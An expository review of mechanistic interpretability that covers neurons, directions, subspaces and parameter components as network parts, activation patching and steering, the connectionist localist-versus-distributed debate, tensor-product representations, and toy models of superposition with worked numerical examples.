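# Neurons, Activation Directions, Subspaces and Parameter Components as the Parts of a Neural Network's Mechanism

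## What counts as a part of a network's mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic, and training sets the numbers in it (the weights, or parameters) by repeatedly making small adjustments until the outputs improve. Nobody designs the network's internal pieces or records what each weight is for, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network to find out which pieces do what.

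*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because any of their values are hidden. Recording these billions of numbers doesn't by itself explain a network's behaviour. To explain it, researchers have to group the numbers into working parts, and they disagree about which grouping is right. The main candidates for these parts are single neurons, directions in the space of activations, subspaces of several dimensions, and components of the weights.

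### One input through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It starts with a vector for each token in the text, an ordered list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every value the network computes on a given input is an activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

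*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token's vector passes through the network as a running total, called the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the current total by a matrix, a grid of weights that turns one vector into another by taking weighted sums. It writes to the stream by adding its result to the total. The processing happens in attention heads and in a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, rather than in the stream itself.

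An attention head moves information from one token to another. If xⱼ is the stream at token j, the head multiplies each xⱼ by a matrix V, adds up the results in proportions Aᵢⱼ that set how much token i draws on token j, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix O. It therefore adds O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ to the stream at token i. Two other matrices determine the proportions, so where a head takes information from is determined separately from what information it takes. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can study each head separately.

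The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes W₂ σ(W₁x). The matrix W₁ produces a long list of weighted sums, the nonlinearity σ acts on each sum separately, and W₂ maps the results back to the stream's dimension. A common choice of σ, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The word "neurons" usually refers to the values just after σ.

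An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. This shortage of dimensions is one reason for superposition, the storing of features along overlapping directions.

### Basis, direction and subspace

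Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Their activations on any input define a point on a graph, with the first neuron on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. These two axes are the neuron basis. A direction is any straight line through the origin, and most such lines lie between the axes. A point's position along a direction is a weighted sum of the two activations. For example, the position along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. If the activations are 3 and 4, the position is 5 along this direction and 0 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), even though neither activation is zero.

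A subspace is a set of directions taken together. With three neurons, any flat plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers use, distinguishes planes that lie along the neuron axes, which amount to groups of neurons, from tilted planes, which do not. A layer of n neurons has n single neurons and 2ⁿ groups of them to examine, but infinitely many directions. The network does not contain the coefficients that define a tilted direction, such as 0.6 and 0.8, so the researcher has to find them with an extra tool like a classifier or an autoencoder, which can introduce its own errors.

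The choice of axes does not matter in the residual stream. One could rotate the stream's coordinates, rotate every matrix connected to the stream to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. The axes do matter inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU, for example, turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first, so that one of them runs through the point, would make its coordinates roughly (1.41, 0), which the ReLU would leave unchanged. Coordinates of this kind, where the nonlinearity acts along the axes, form a privileged basis. This gives some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons, but how often they do has to be determined by experiment.

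### Mechanisms

In the philosophy of science, *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Its standard example is the chemical synapse, where one neuron releases transmitter molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and depolarize the next neuron. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. An account of a mechanism must include both. A description that runs from A to B to C has a gap if it leaves out what A does to bring about B, even if it describes A and B well.

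Other definitions followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal one that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for it. This definition drops the requirement of regularity and identifies a mechanism by the phenomenon it is responsible for, so what counts as part of the mechanism depends on what one set out to explain.

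Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that interpretability researchers seek explanations of this kind. Suppose the phenomenon is that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The entities might be certain heads and neurons. One activity might be copying information about the tower to the last token, and the organization would include the order of the layers and which later parts use the output of earlier ones. By this standard, a list of the neurons that respond strongly to the prompt is not yet an explanation, because it identifies entities but leaves out what they do and how they connect.

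The definition is deliberately loose about what a part is. Some philosophers require only that a part make an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. Stuart Glennan, one of the first to define mechanisms in this tradition, also required that researchers could in principle remove the part and study it in another setting. That requirement may be too strict even for some short-lived parts in biochemistry.

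### Decomposition and localization

*Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson's study of how life scientists find mechanisms, describes two strategies, decomposition and localization. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, an essay on their work by the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system into component parts, from functional decomposition, which divides its task into component operations. Localization is the hypothesis that a particular part carries out a particular operation. For a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, a functional decomposition might be "find the subject, check whether it is plural, choose the verb form", and a structural decomposition might be a list of attention heads. An example of localization would be the claim that head 7 finds the subject.

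Early localizations tend to be crude. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, gives the example of Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This is a direct localization, which identifies where something happens but not how. In 1874, Carl Wernicke split language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas, which is a complex localization. Later research often finds feedback as well. One model of the macaque visual system has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all possible connections, but different regions still handle colour, shape and movement.

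Localization requires less than its critics often suppose. Ylikoski notes that a part need not be one continuous region, serve only one function, or sit in a linear chain of processing. So an operation shared by four hundred neurons may still have a location, and a neuron involved in several operations may still count as a part. Localization does assume that the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a component matter more to its properties than interactions between components, and that a researcher can make sense of the component's function in isolation. This assumption can fail, but a failed localization is still useful because it may show that the researcher divided the task wrongly or not finely enough.

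A mechanism's parts may also fail to match the steps a person would expect, which Bechtel illustrates with a steam engine. An engineer asked to keep the engine's speed constant might write a program that measures the speed, compares it with a target and adjusts a valve. James Watt's governor does the job with hinged arms on a spinning spindle. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage closes the valve. The governor has parts with distinct jobs, but those parts do not correspond to the program's steps. Likewise, a search for a network component that performs an expected step could find nothing, even if the network is perfectly decomposable.

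### Interventions

Activations often correlate with a property that has no role in producing the output, so researchers test a proposed part by changing it. Ablation removes the part's contribution by fixing the activation at zero, at its average over many inputs, or at its value on an unrelated input. If the behaviour persists, the part was not necessary for it under those conditions.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". A run on the clean prompt supplies the activation of interest. A run on the corrupted prompt then uses that activation in place of the one the model would have computed there. The result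 is measured by how far the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", moves back toward its clean value. As an invented example, if the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Path patching replaces only what one chosen part sends to another.

What activation patching tests depends on the direction of the swap. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can give different results when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, patching in either one restores it, but ablating only one changes nothing.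 *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single block, that without further assumptions the effect of patching a part does not bound the effect of deleting it from the weights, or vice versa. Ablations are also harder to interpret in real transformers because other attention heads sometimes compensate for the ablated one.

Most studies patch one place at a time, which can hide interactions. A cubic formula in two quantities x and y has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) vanish whenever either quantity stays at its baseline of zero. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports this 30% share for idealised connections, rising to 71.4% with five quantities. It also reports that in 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when both places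 changed together. An effect measured at one head may therefore not carry over to a circuit in which other parts change too.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. Researchers commonly compute the vector by subtracting activations under one condition from those under a contrasting one, as in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how language models process positive and negative sentiment.

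Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model that refuses harmful requests to illustrate what such tests can show. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works on the prompts tested. That result alone does not establish that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

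### Two meanings of "feature"

Much writing on interpretability is hard to follow because "feature" has two meanings. It can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend using the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal item that carries information and "content" for what the information is about.

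Researchers do not use "feature" consistently. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, which makes it a vehicle (something that carries information), and treat its meaning as a separate question. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the content and to call each vehicle by its own name, such as "neuron" or "direction". One can then ask whether a model represents a user's age and, separately, whether a neuron or a direction carries that information, since answering the first question does not answer the second.

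### Four candidate parts

Neurons are defined by the network's architecture and can be checked one by one, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Directions can span several neurons, and researchers now find them in large numbers with sparse dictionaries, which are large learned collections of directions of which only a few are active on any input. Subspaces allow for features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Parameter components are vectors in weight space that add up to the whole network's parameters. They do not vary with the input, so they are candidates for the operations the network performs rather than for the information it operates on.

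Attention heads and whole layers also count as parts. They are easy to list, but each has many roles. Mueller and colleagues treat full layers as a starting point for finer-grained analysis.

The choice of parts matters because researchers make it before they draw a circuit, a subset of parts and connections that they claim produces a behaviour. In the earlier example of two neurons at 3 and 4, if the network carries one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6), the readings are 5 and 0, so only the first feature is present. Ablating the first neuron, by setting it to zero, lowers the first reading to 3.2 but also moves the second from 0 to −2.4, which disturbs a feature that was absent. Removing the first direction instead lowers its reading to 0 and leaves the other at 0. A circuit drawn over neurons would therefore connect the first neuron to both features, while one drawn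 over directions would give each feature its own node.

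## The earlier debate over localist and distributed representation

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists modelled memory, reading and language with networks of simple units, the counterparts of the neurons in today's networks. They disagreed about whether a single unit should stand for a single item, such as a word or a face.

### One unit per item, or many

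In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local (later writers say "localist") if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many entities.

Suppose a network has to represent a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, with units that are either on (1) or off (0). A localist code gives each of the four its own unit, so the red circle is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the blue square is (0, 0, 0, 1). A distributed code could instead have units for red, blue, circle and square, so the red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the blue square is (0, 1, 0, 1). Both codes need four units here, but with ten colours and ten shapes the localist code needs 100 and the distributed code needs only 20.

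The distributed code can be ambiguous when two shapes appear together. A red circle and a blue square turn on all four units, and so do a red square and a blue circle, so the pattern does not specify which colour goes with which shape. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. The localist code distinguishes the two pairs, giving (1, 0, 0, 1) for the first and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the second.

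Each unit in this distributed code still has one clear meaning. In a note that uses similar coloured shapes, the AI company Anthropic argues that the term "distributed" conflates composition, which builds an item's code from its properties, with superposition, and that the two are in tension.

Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose the units represent a point's position in a space of k dimensions. A localist code divides the space into small separate zones with one unit each, so a million units covering six dimensions allow only ten steps along each. Coarse coding, a distributed scheme, uses large, overlapping zones, and the code changes whenever the point crosses the edge of one. A line through the space passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius, r, of it, so with n units, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies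 accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. The gain disappears if many points are present at once, because each zone then contains several of them and the pattern of active units no longer distinguishes them.

A distributed code is useful only if later units can extract information from it. Hinton and colleagues give the example of strings made of w or l, then i or e, then g or f, where only "wig" and "leg" are words. With one unit per letter, no choice of connection strengths lets a single output unit pick out the words, because "wig" and "leg" together use the same letters as "weg" and "lig". The two pairs therefore supply the same total input, so the output unit cannot be above its threshold for both words and below it for both non-words. Adding units for the combinations "wi" and "le" solves the problem.

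Hinton and colleagues also tested what happens when a network with a distributed code loses a unit. Their network had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for meanings, and it learned arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words with 99.9% accuracy. Each word used many of the intermediate units. Removing one typically made several words slightly less reliable, whereas a localist network would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and 83 of these produced exactly the meaning of another word. A small effect from ablating one unit in such a network is therefore weak evidence that the unit does nothing.

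Hinton and colleagues' case for distributed representation was compatible with localization. They described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They expected the brain to have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed codes inside each module.

### Smolensky's change of coordinates

If a network represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, one can describe its state by listing either the activity of each unit or the strength of each pattern. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1986 that these descriptions use two coordinate systems for the same state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) credits him with the idea that a basis not aligned with individual neurons can reveal interpretable structure.

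For example, suppose two neurons represent one concept by the pattern (2, 1) and another by the pattern (1, 2). If the first concept is present with strength 1 and the second with strength 2, the activity is (2, 1) + 2·(1, 2) = (4, 5). Neither neuron stands for either concept, but the activities a and b still determine both strengths, which are (2a − b)/3 = 1 and (2b − a)/3 = 2.

A researcher who searches only the neuron basis can therefore miss structure in the network. *Finding Alignments* describes a small network in which a search over single hidden neurons fails to find two expected variables. After a change of basis, the first two hidden dimensions equal the first and second inputs. The search failed because of the arbitrary choice of basis.

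The two descriptions are equally good as long as the network only adds and scales. A nonlinearity such as the ReLU favors the neuron description because it acts on each neuron separately. If the concepts above have strengths 1 and −1, the neurons' activity is (1, −1). The ReLU changes this to (1, 0), which corresponds to concept strengths of 2/3 and −1/3. The first concept loses a third of its strength, and the size of that loss depends on the strength of the second.

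In 1988, Smolensky hypothesized that a complete and precise account of intuitive processes, such as fluent speech, is generally tractable only at the level of units. Descriptions in terms of concepts would be approximations, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If he was right, a circuit drawn over meaningful directions could describe a network's behaviour well and still leave errors that only the neurons and weights explain. He thought a serious empirical test of the connectionist approach was at least a decade away.

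### What "distributed" means

In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to sort out the several ways connectionists used the word "distributed". According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he thought the most common meaning, that an item is spread over many units, was too weak, because mental images, as traditional theories describe them, are also spread over many brain cells. He proposed superposition as a stronger criterion. Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. These resources may be units that take part in several patterns, or a single set of weights that stores several associations.

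This definition is broader than the modern sense of the word, which also requires that one can read the overlapping features back. It is also a matter of degree, since two items may share all of their units or only some. Nor does it separate connectionist models from their rivals. LibreTexts notes that a traditional network of concepts, in which "canary" and "robin" might share the feature "has wings", also meets the definition. Van Gelder himself later suggested, in *Distributed vs. local representation*, that it might be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources.

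Other writers defined the terms by geometry. In *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), a code is localist if the patterns for different items are orthogonal (at right angles) and distributed if they are not. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal, so a code that used them for two items would be localist by this definition. Hinton and colleagues would call it distributed because each item involves both neurons. Much of the argument about whether a network is localist depends on whether one counts neurons or directions.

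### The case for localist units

By 2000, fully distributed models dominated connectionist psychology. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, Page (2000) argued that psychologists had underestimated localist models. He defined a localist model as one that contains localist units, even if it also contains distributed representations. A network with units for red and circle would qualify if it also had a unit for red circles. Page proposed a general localist model that shares many properties of distributed models and handles some problems that are difficult for them.

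Plaut and McClelland replied in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* that a theorist who decides what each unit means has too much freedom. They preferred to let a network learn representations that solve its task and then study them. Page answered in *Sticking to the manifesto* that none of his critics had questioned whether localist models were viable. Plaut and McClelland's objection bears less on trained networks, where nobody assigns meanings to the hidden units and the question is what kind of units learning produces.

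In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers brought evidence from the brain into the debate. He argued that recordings of single cells that respond very selectively, for instance to one familiar person, fit localist theories better than distributed ones. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that he had taken too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can include quite selective units. Bowers answered that he used "grandmother cell" to mean only what psychologists mean by a localist unit, and that the recordings were consistent with such cells.

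Finding selective cells does not settle whether a representation is localist or distributed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding the individually selective neurons. But lesion and stimulation experiments indicate that face-selective neurons contribute to perceiving faces. A selective cell can therefore contribute to a behaviour even when other cells also carry the information.

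In work published in 2014, Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, to hold several words in memory at once using the same units. This raises the problem of the red circle and the blue square, because blending two distributed patterns can produce an ambiguous one. The network learned units that each responded to one letter or word, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once. On this account, selective units are a learned solution to the binding problem and should appear mainly where a network must keep several things active at once.

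A 2005 study by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, which LibreTexts describes, tested how a unit's selectivity relates to the effect of removing it. The psychologist Martha Farah had argued that damage to a distributed network can impair one ability and spare another, so such a pattern in patients does not prove that the brain localizes those abilities. Medler and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the damaged networks were distributed internally. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, measured how local each unit's function was and then removed the units one at a time. The more local the unit, the more severe and specific the deficit. This is a single small network, but it shows that a network built by connectionist methods can contain localist units, so researchers have to examine the hidden units to learn whether a network is distributed.

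### The challenge from structure

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a different objection to connectionism, based on the claim that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs, they argued, can also think that dogs chase cats. In a traditional symbolic system this follows from the design, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions. A network that only associates patterns could learn one without the other. They concluded that the mind is not connectionist at the cognitive level, and that the standard arguments for connectionism make sense only if connectionism describes the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

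Simply adding the patterns for a sentence's words cannot meet this challenge, because both sentences about cats and dogs would get the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues had already suggested in 1986 combining each item with its role into a new pattern and then adding up those new patterns. Smolensky (1990) supplied an exact operation for combining an item with its role, the tensor product, as part of an attempt to give connectionist networks the power of symbols.

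The items are called fillers, and each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors is a grid containing every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. As an invented example, let cats be (2, 1) and dogs be (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the sentence "cats chase dogs" works out as follows:

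| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Dogs as object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum, the code for the sentence | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |

"Dogs chase cats" gives rows of 3, −1 and 4, 2, so the two sentences have different codes. To find the subject of the first sentence, we multiply each row of its code by the subject role and add the products, which gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), which is cats. The same steps with the object role give (1, 3), which is dogs. This recovery, called unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

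None of the four numbers in the code stands for cats or for the subject. The 3 in the corner, for example, is 2 from cats plus 1 from dogs. A linear operation can still extract the whole structure. The possible subjects span a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional code, and so do the possible objects. If a network stored sentences this way, "the subject" would be a subspace, and a word would have a different direction in each role.

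### Tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn to use them through training. They first guessed which roles a network uses, then fit a tensor-product formula, W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, to the network's internal vectors. Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answer.

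Their first test used networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They trained each of four architectures ten times on each task. With roles that count each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula's average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3% in the other. It failed when every letter had the same role, as it should if the networks store order. It also did worse when a letter's role was its pair of neighbours, although that scheme has 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so its success is not only due to having many adjustable numbers.

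McCoy and colleagues then examined the vector that each of seven language models produced for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave the decoder the formula's approximation of the vector instead. For simple sentences, the reconstruction was perfect. For more varied sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, and the decoder often did better with the approximation than with the real vector. They interpret this as evidence that the models have tensor-product structure plus noise.

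The decoder was a separate network, so that experiment could not show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test this, the researchers replaced the vectors for the task input in every layer of one model, GPT-OSS-20b, on problems in arithmetic, logic, code and language. The model's behaviour changed little. They also edited a sentence inside the model, moving "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if "clever" had described the lawyer in the input.

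Ordinary directions could also describe this, with one direction for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". With 50,000 words and 20 roles, that would take a million directions, whereas a tensor product needs 50,020 vectors and a rule for combining them. McCoy and colleagues favour the tensor product account because their formula generalizes. When they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was. A dictionary with one entry per combination would have had no entry for that case. So a list of directions may omit relations between the directions for different combinations that the network relies on.

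This evidence only partly explains the mechanism. The researchers chose the roles, and a rich set of roles can fit the network's vectors even if the network uses a simpler set. They also claim only that the vectors have the form of tensor products, not that the networks compute tensor products. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, this describes the mechanism's entities but not the activities that produce them.

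### What the debate settled

Researchers stopped treating localist and distributed codes as a strict choice. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000), a commentary on Page's article, already argued that almost all representations have aspects of both, depending on which properties of the data one considers. The code with units for red, blue, circle and square is localist for colours and distributed for coloured shapes. Tensor products partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by showing that a distributed code can carry structure. Researchers still dispute whether a network that uses tensor products is an alternative to a symbolic system or merely an implementation of one.

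The connectionists left no general method for finding the right coordinates in a network that nobody designed. Hu and colleagues observe that interpretability research has since moved, as neuroscience did, from selective single units to patterns across populations. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against smaller and larger units. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the layer also carries the computation, and one who finds a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

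## How a layer stores more features than it has neurons

Smolensky's change of coordinates recovers two concepts from two neurons. Three concepts on two neurons would give two equations in three unknowns, so no change of coordinates could recover all three in general. A network can still store more concepts than it has neurons if most of them are absent from most inputs, as many are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that language models store information about several of its authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of them would almost never be active, so a network can save space by using it for other features too.

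### The definition of superposition

Suppose the inputs have d features, with values f₁ to f_d, and a layer has m dimensions, one for each neuron. Each feature has a direction wᵢ, which is a list of m numbers. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

In matrix form, this is h = Wf, where the columns of W are the directions. A decoder is any procedure that estimates the values f from the activations h.

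*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error to the feature's variance. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

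A layer can satisfy this definition even if it has as many neurons as features. Smolensky's patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) satisfy it because they overlap and one can still recover both strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that adopts the definition, therefore also counts the recoverable features per dimension. A layer stores more features than it has neurons only if this count is above 1.

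### Polysemantic neurons from a rotation

Suppose one neuron represents whether a text is in French and another represents whether it mentions a dog. The direction for French is (1, 0) and the direction for dogs is (0, 1). If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both French and dogs, so a researcher who examined the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic.

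This example has no superposition, because the new directions are orthogonal (their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0) and rotating them back recovers both values exactly. Polysemantic neurons may therefore mean only that a researcher is using the wrong axes. In that case, a layer of m neurons still has at most m feature directions, and the researcher needs to find them.

### Two features in one dimension

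Suppose the features for French and dogs share a single dimension. Each is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. Let h be the value for French minus the value for dogs. The two directions are then 1 and −1, so they overlap completely.

A decoder with ReLUs can estimate French as ReLU(h) and dogs as ReLU(−h). If only French is present, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only dogs are present, h is −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1, which is also correct. The decoder fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, as it is when both are absent. This happens with probability p², so each feature has an average squared error of p². Its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

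R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 if each feature is present 10% of the time and 0.99 if each is present 1% of the time. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by one constant and add another. Its best estimate for French is h/2 + p, which gives p + 0.5 instead of 1 when only French is present, and p − 0.5 instead of 0 when only dogs are present. Its R² is 1/2, however rare the features are. As Shi and colleagues note, a linear decoder's low score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent from the layer.

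The alternative to sharing is to store only French and always predict that there are no dogs. The total error is then p, compared with 2p² for the shared code and its ReLU decoder. If p is 1%, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network can fit a third feature, such as whether a text is about chess, into two dimensions by spacing the three directions 120 degrees apart. French could be (1, 0), dogs (−0.5, 0.87) and chess (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The decoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and then applies a ReLU.

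| Features present | h | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, at any strength. When two features are active, it recovers each at half its strength, although a decoder built on the assumption that at least one feature is absent could recover the correct values. No decoder can distinguish all three features being active from none being active, because the activations are identical.

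### How much overlap is unavoidable

The total overlap between d feature directions in a layer of m neurons has a lower bound. If every direction has length 1, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders.

This follows from the d-by-d grid of all the dot products, WᵀW. Each diagonal entry is a direction's squared length, which is 1. The grid's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain special directions) add up to the diagonal's total, d, and at most m of them are above zero. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries. This total is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m, so it is at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. The diagonal contributes d, so the squares of the other entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

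For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1.5. The 120-degree arrangement reaches it, since its six ordered pairs each contribute 0.25. For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 7.5, and a regular pentagon reaches it. In large layers, the overlap can be spread across many pairs. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum total is 90,000, but there are nearly 100 million ordered pairs, so a typical dot product could be as small as 0.03.

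The error in recovering features depends on the decoder and on how often features occur together, as well as on how much their directions overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear decoder to recover every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². Decoders that search for a sparse set of features to explain h can work with about k log(d/k) dimensions, if the directions are suitable.

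### The toy models of 2022

These examples show that shared codes can work, but not that training produces them. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it does, using small networks that compress d features into m dimensions and reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable constants. On each input, a feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features are more important than others, so errors on them count for more.

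If there is no ReLU, the network never stores more than m features. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand part falls when the network represents more features, and the right-hand part rises when their directions overlap. In a linear network, the added interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU, a negative dot product between two feature directions causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. A slightly negative b can also cancel small positive readings.

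Sharing dimensions is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse enough. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. A network trained on features that were absent 80% of the time stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When features were absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

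Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured each feature's share of a dimension as |wᵢ|² divided by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the features, including itself, with its direction. In the 120-degree arrangement, for example, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The shares clustered at a few fractions, because the features had formed small groups with regular shapes:

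| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The researchers themselves found some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly a quirk of their model.

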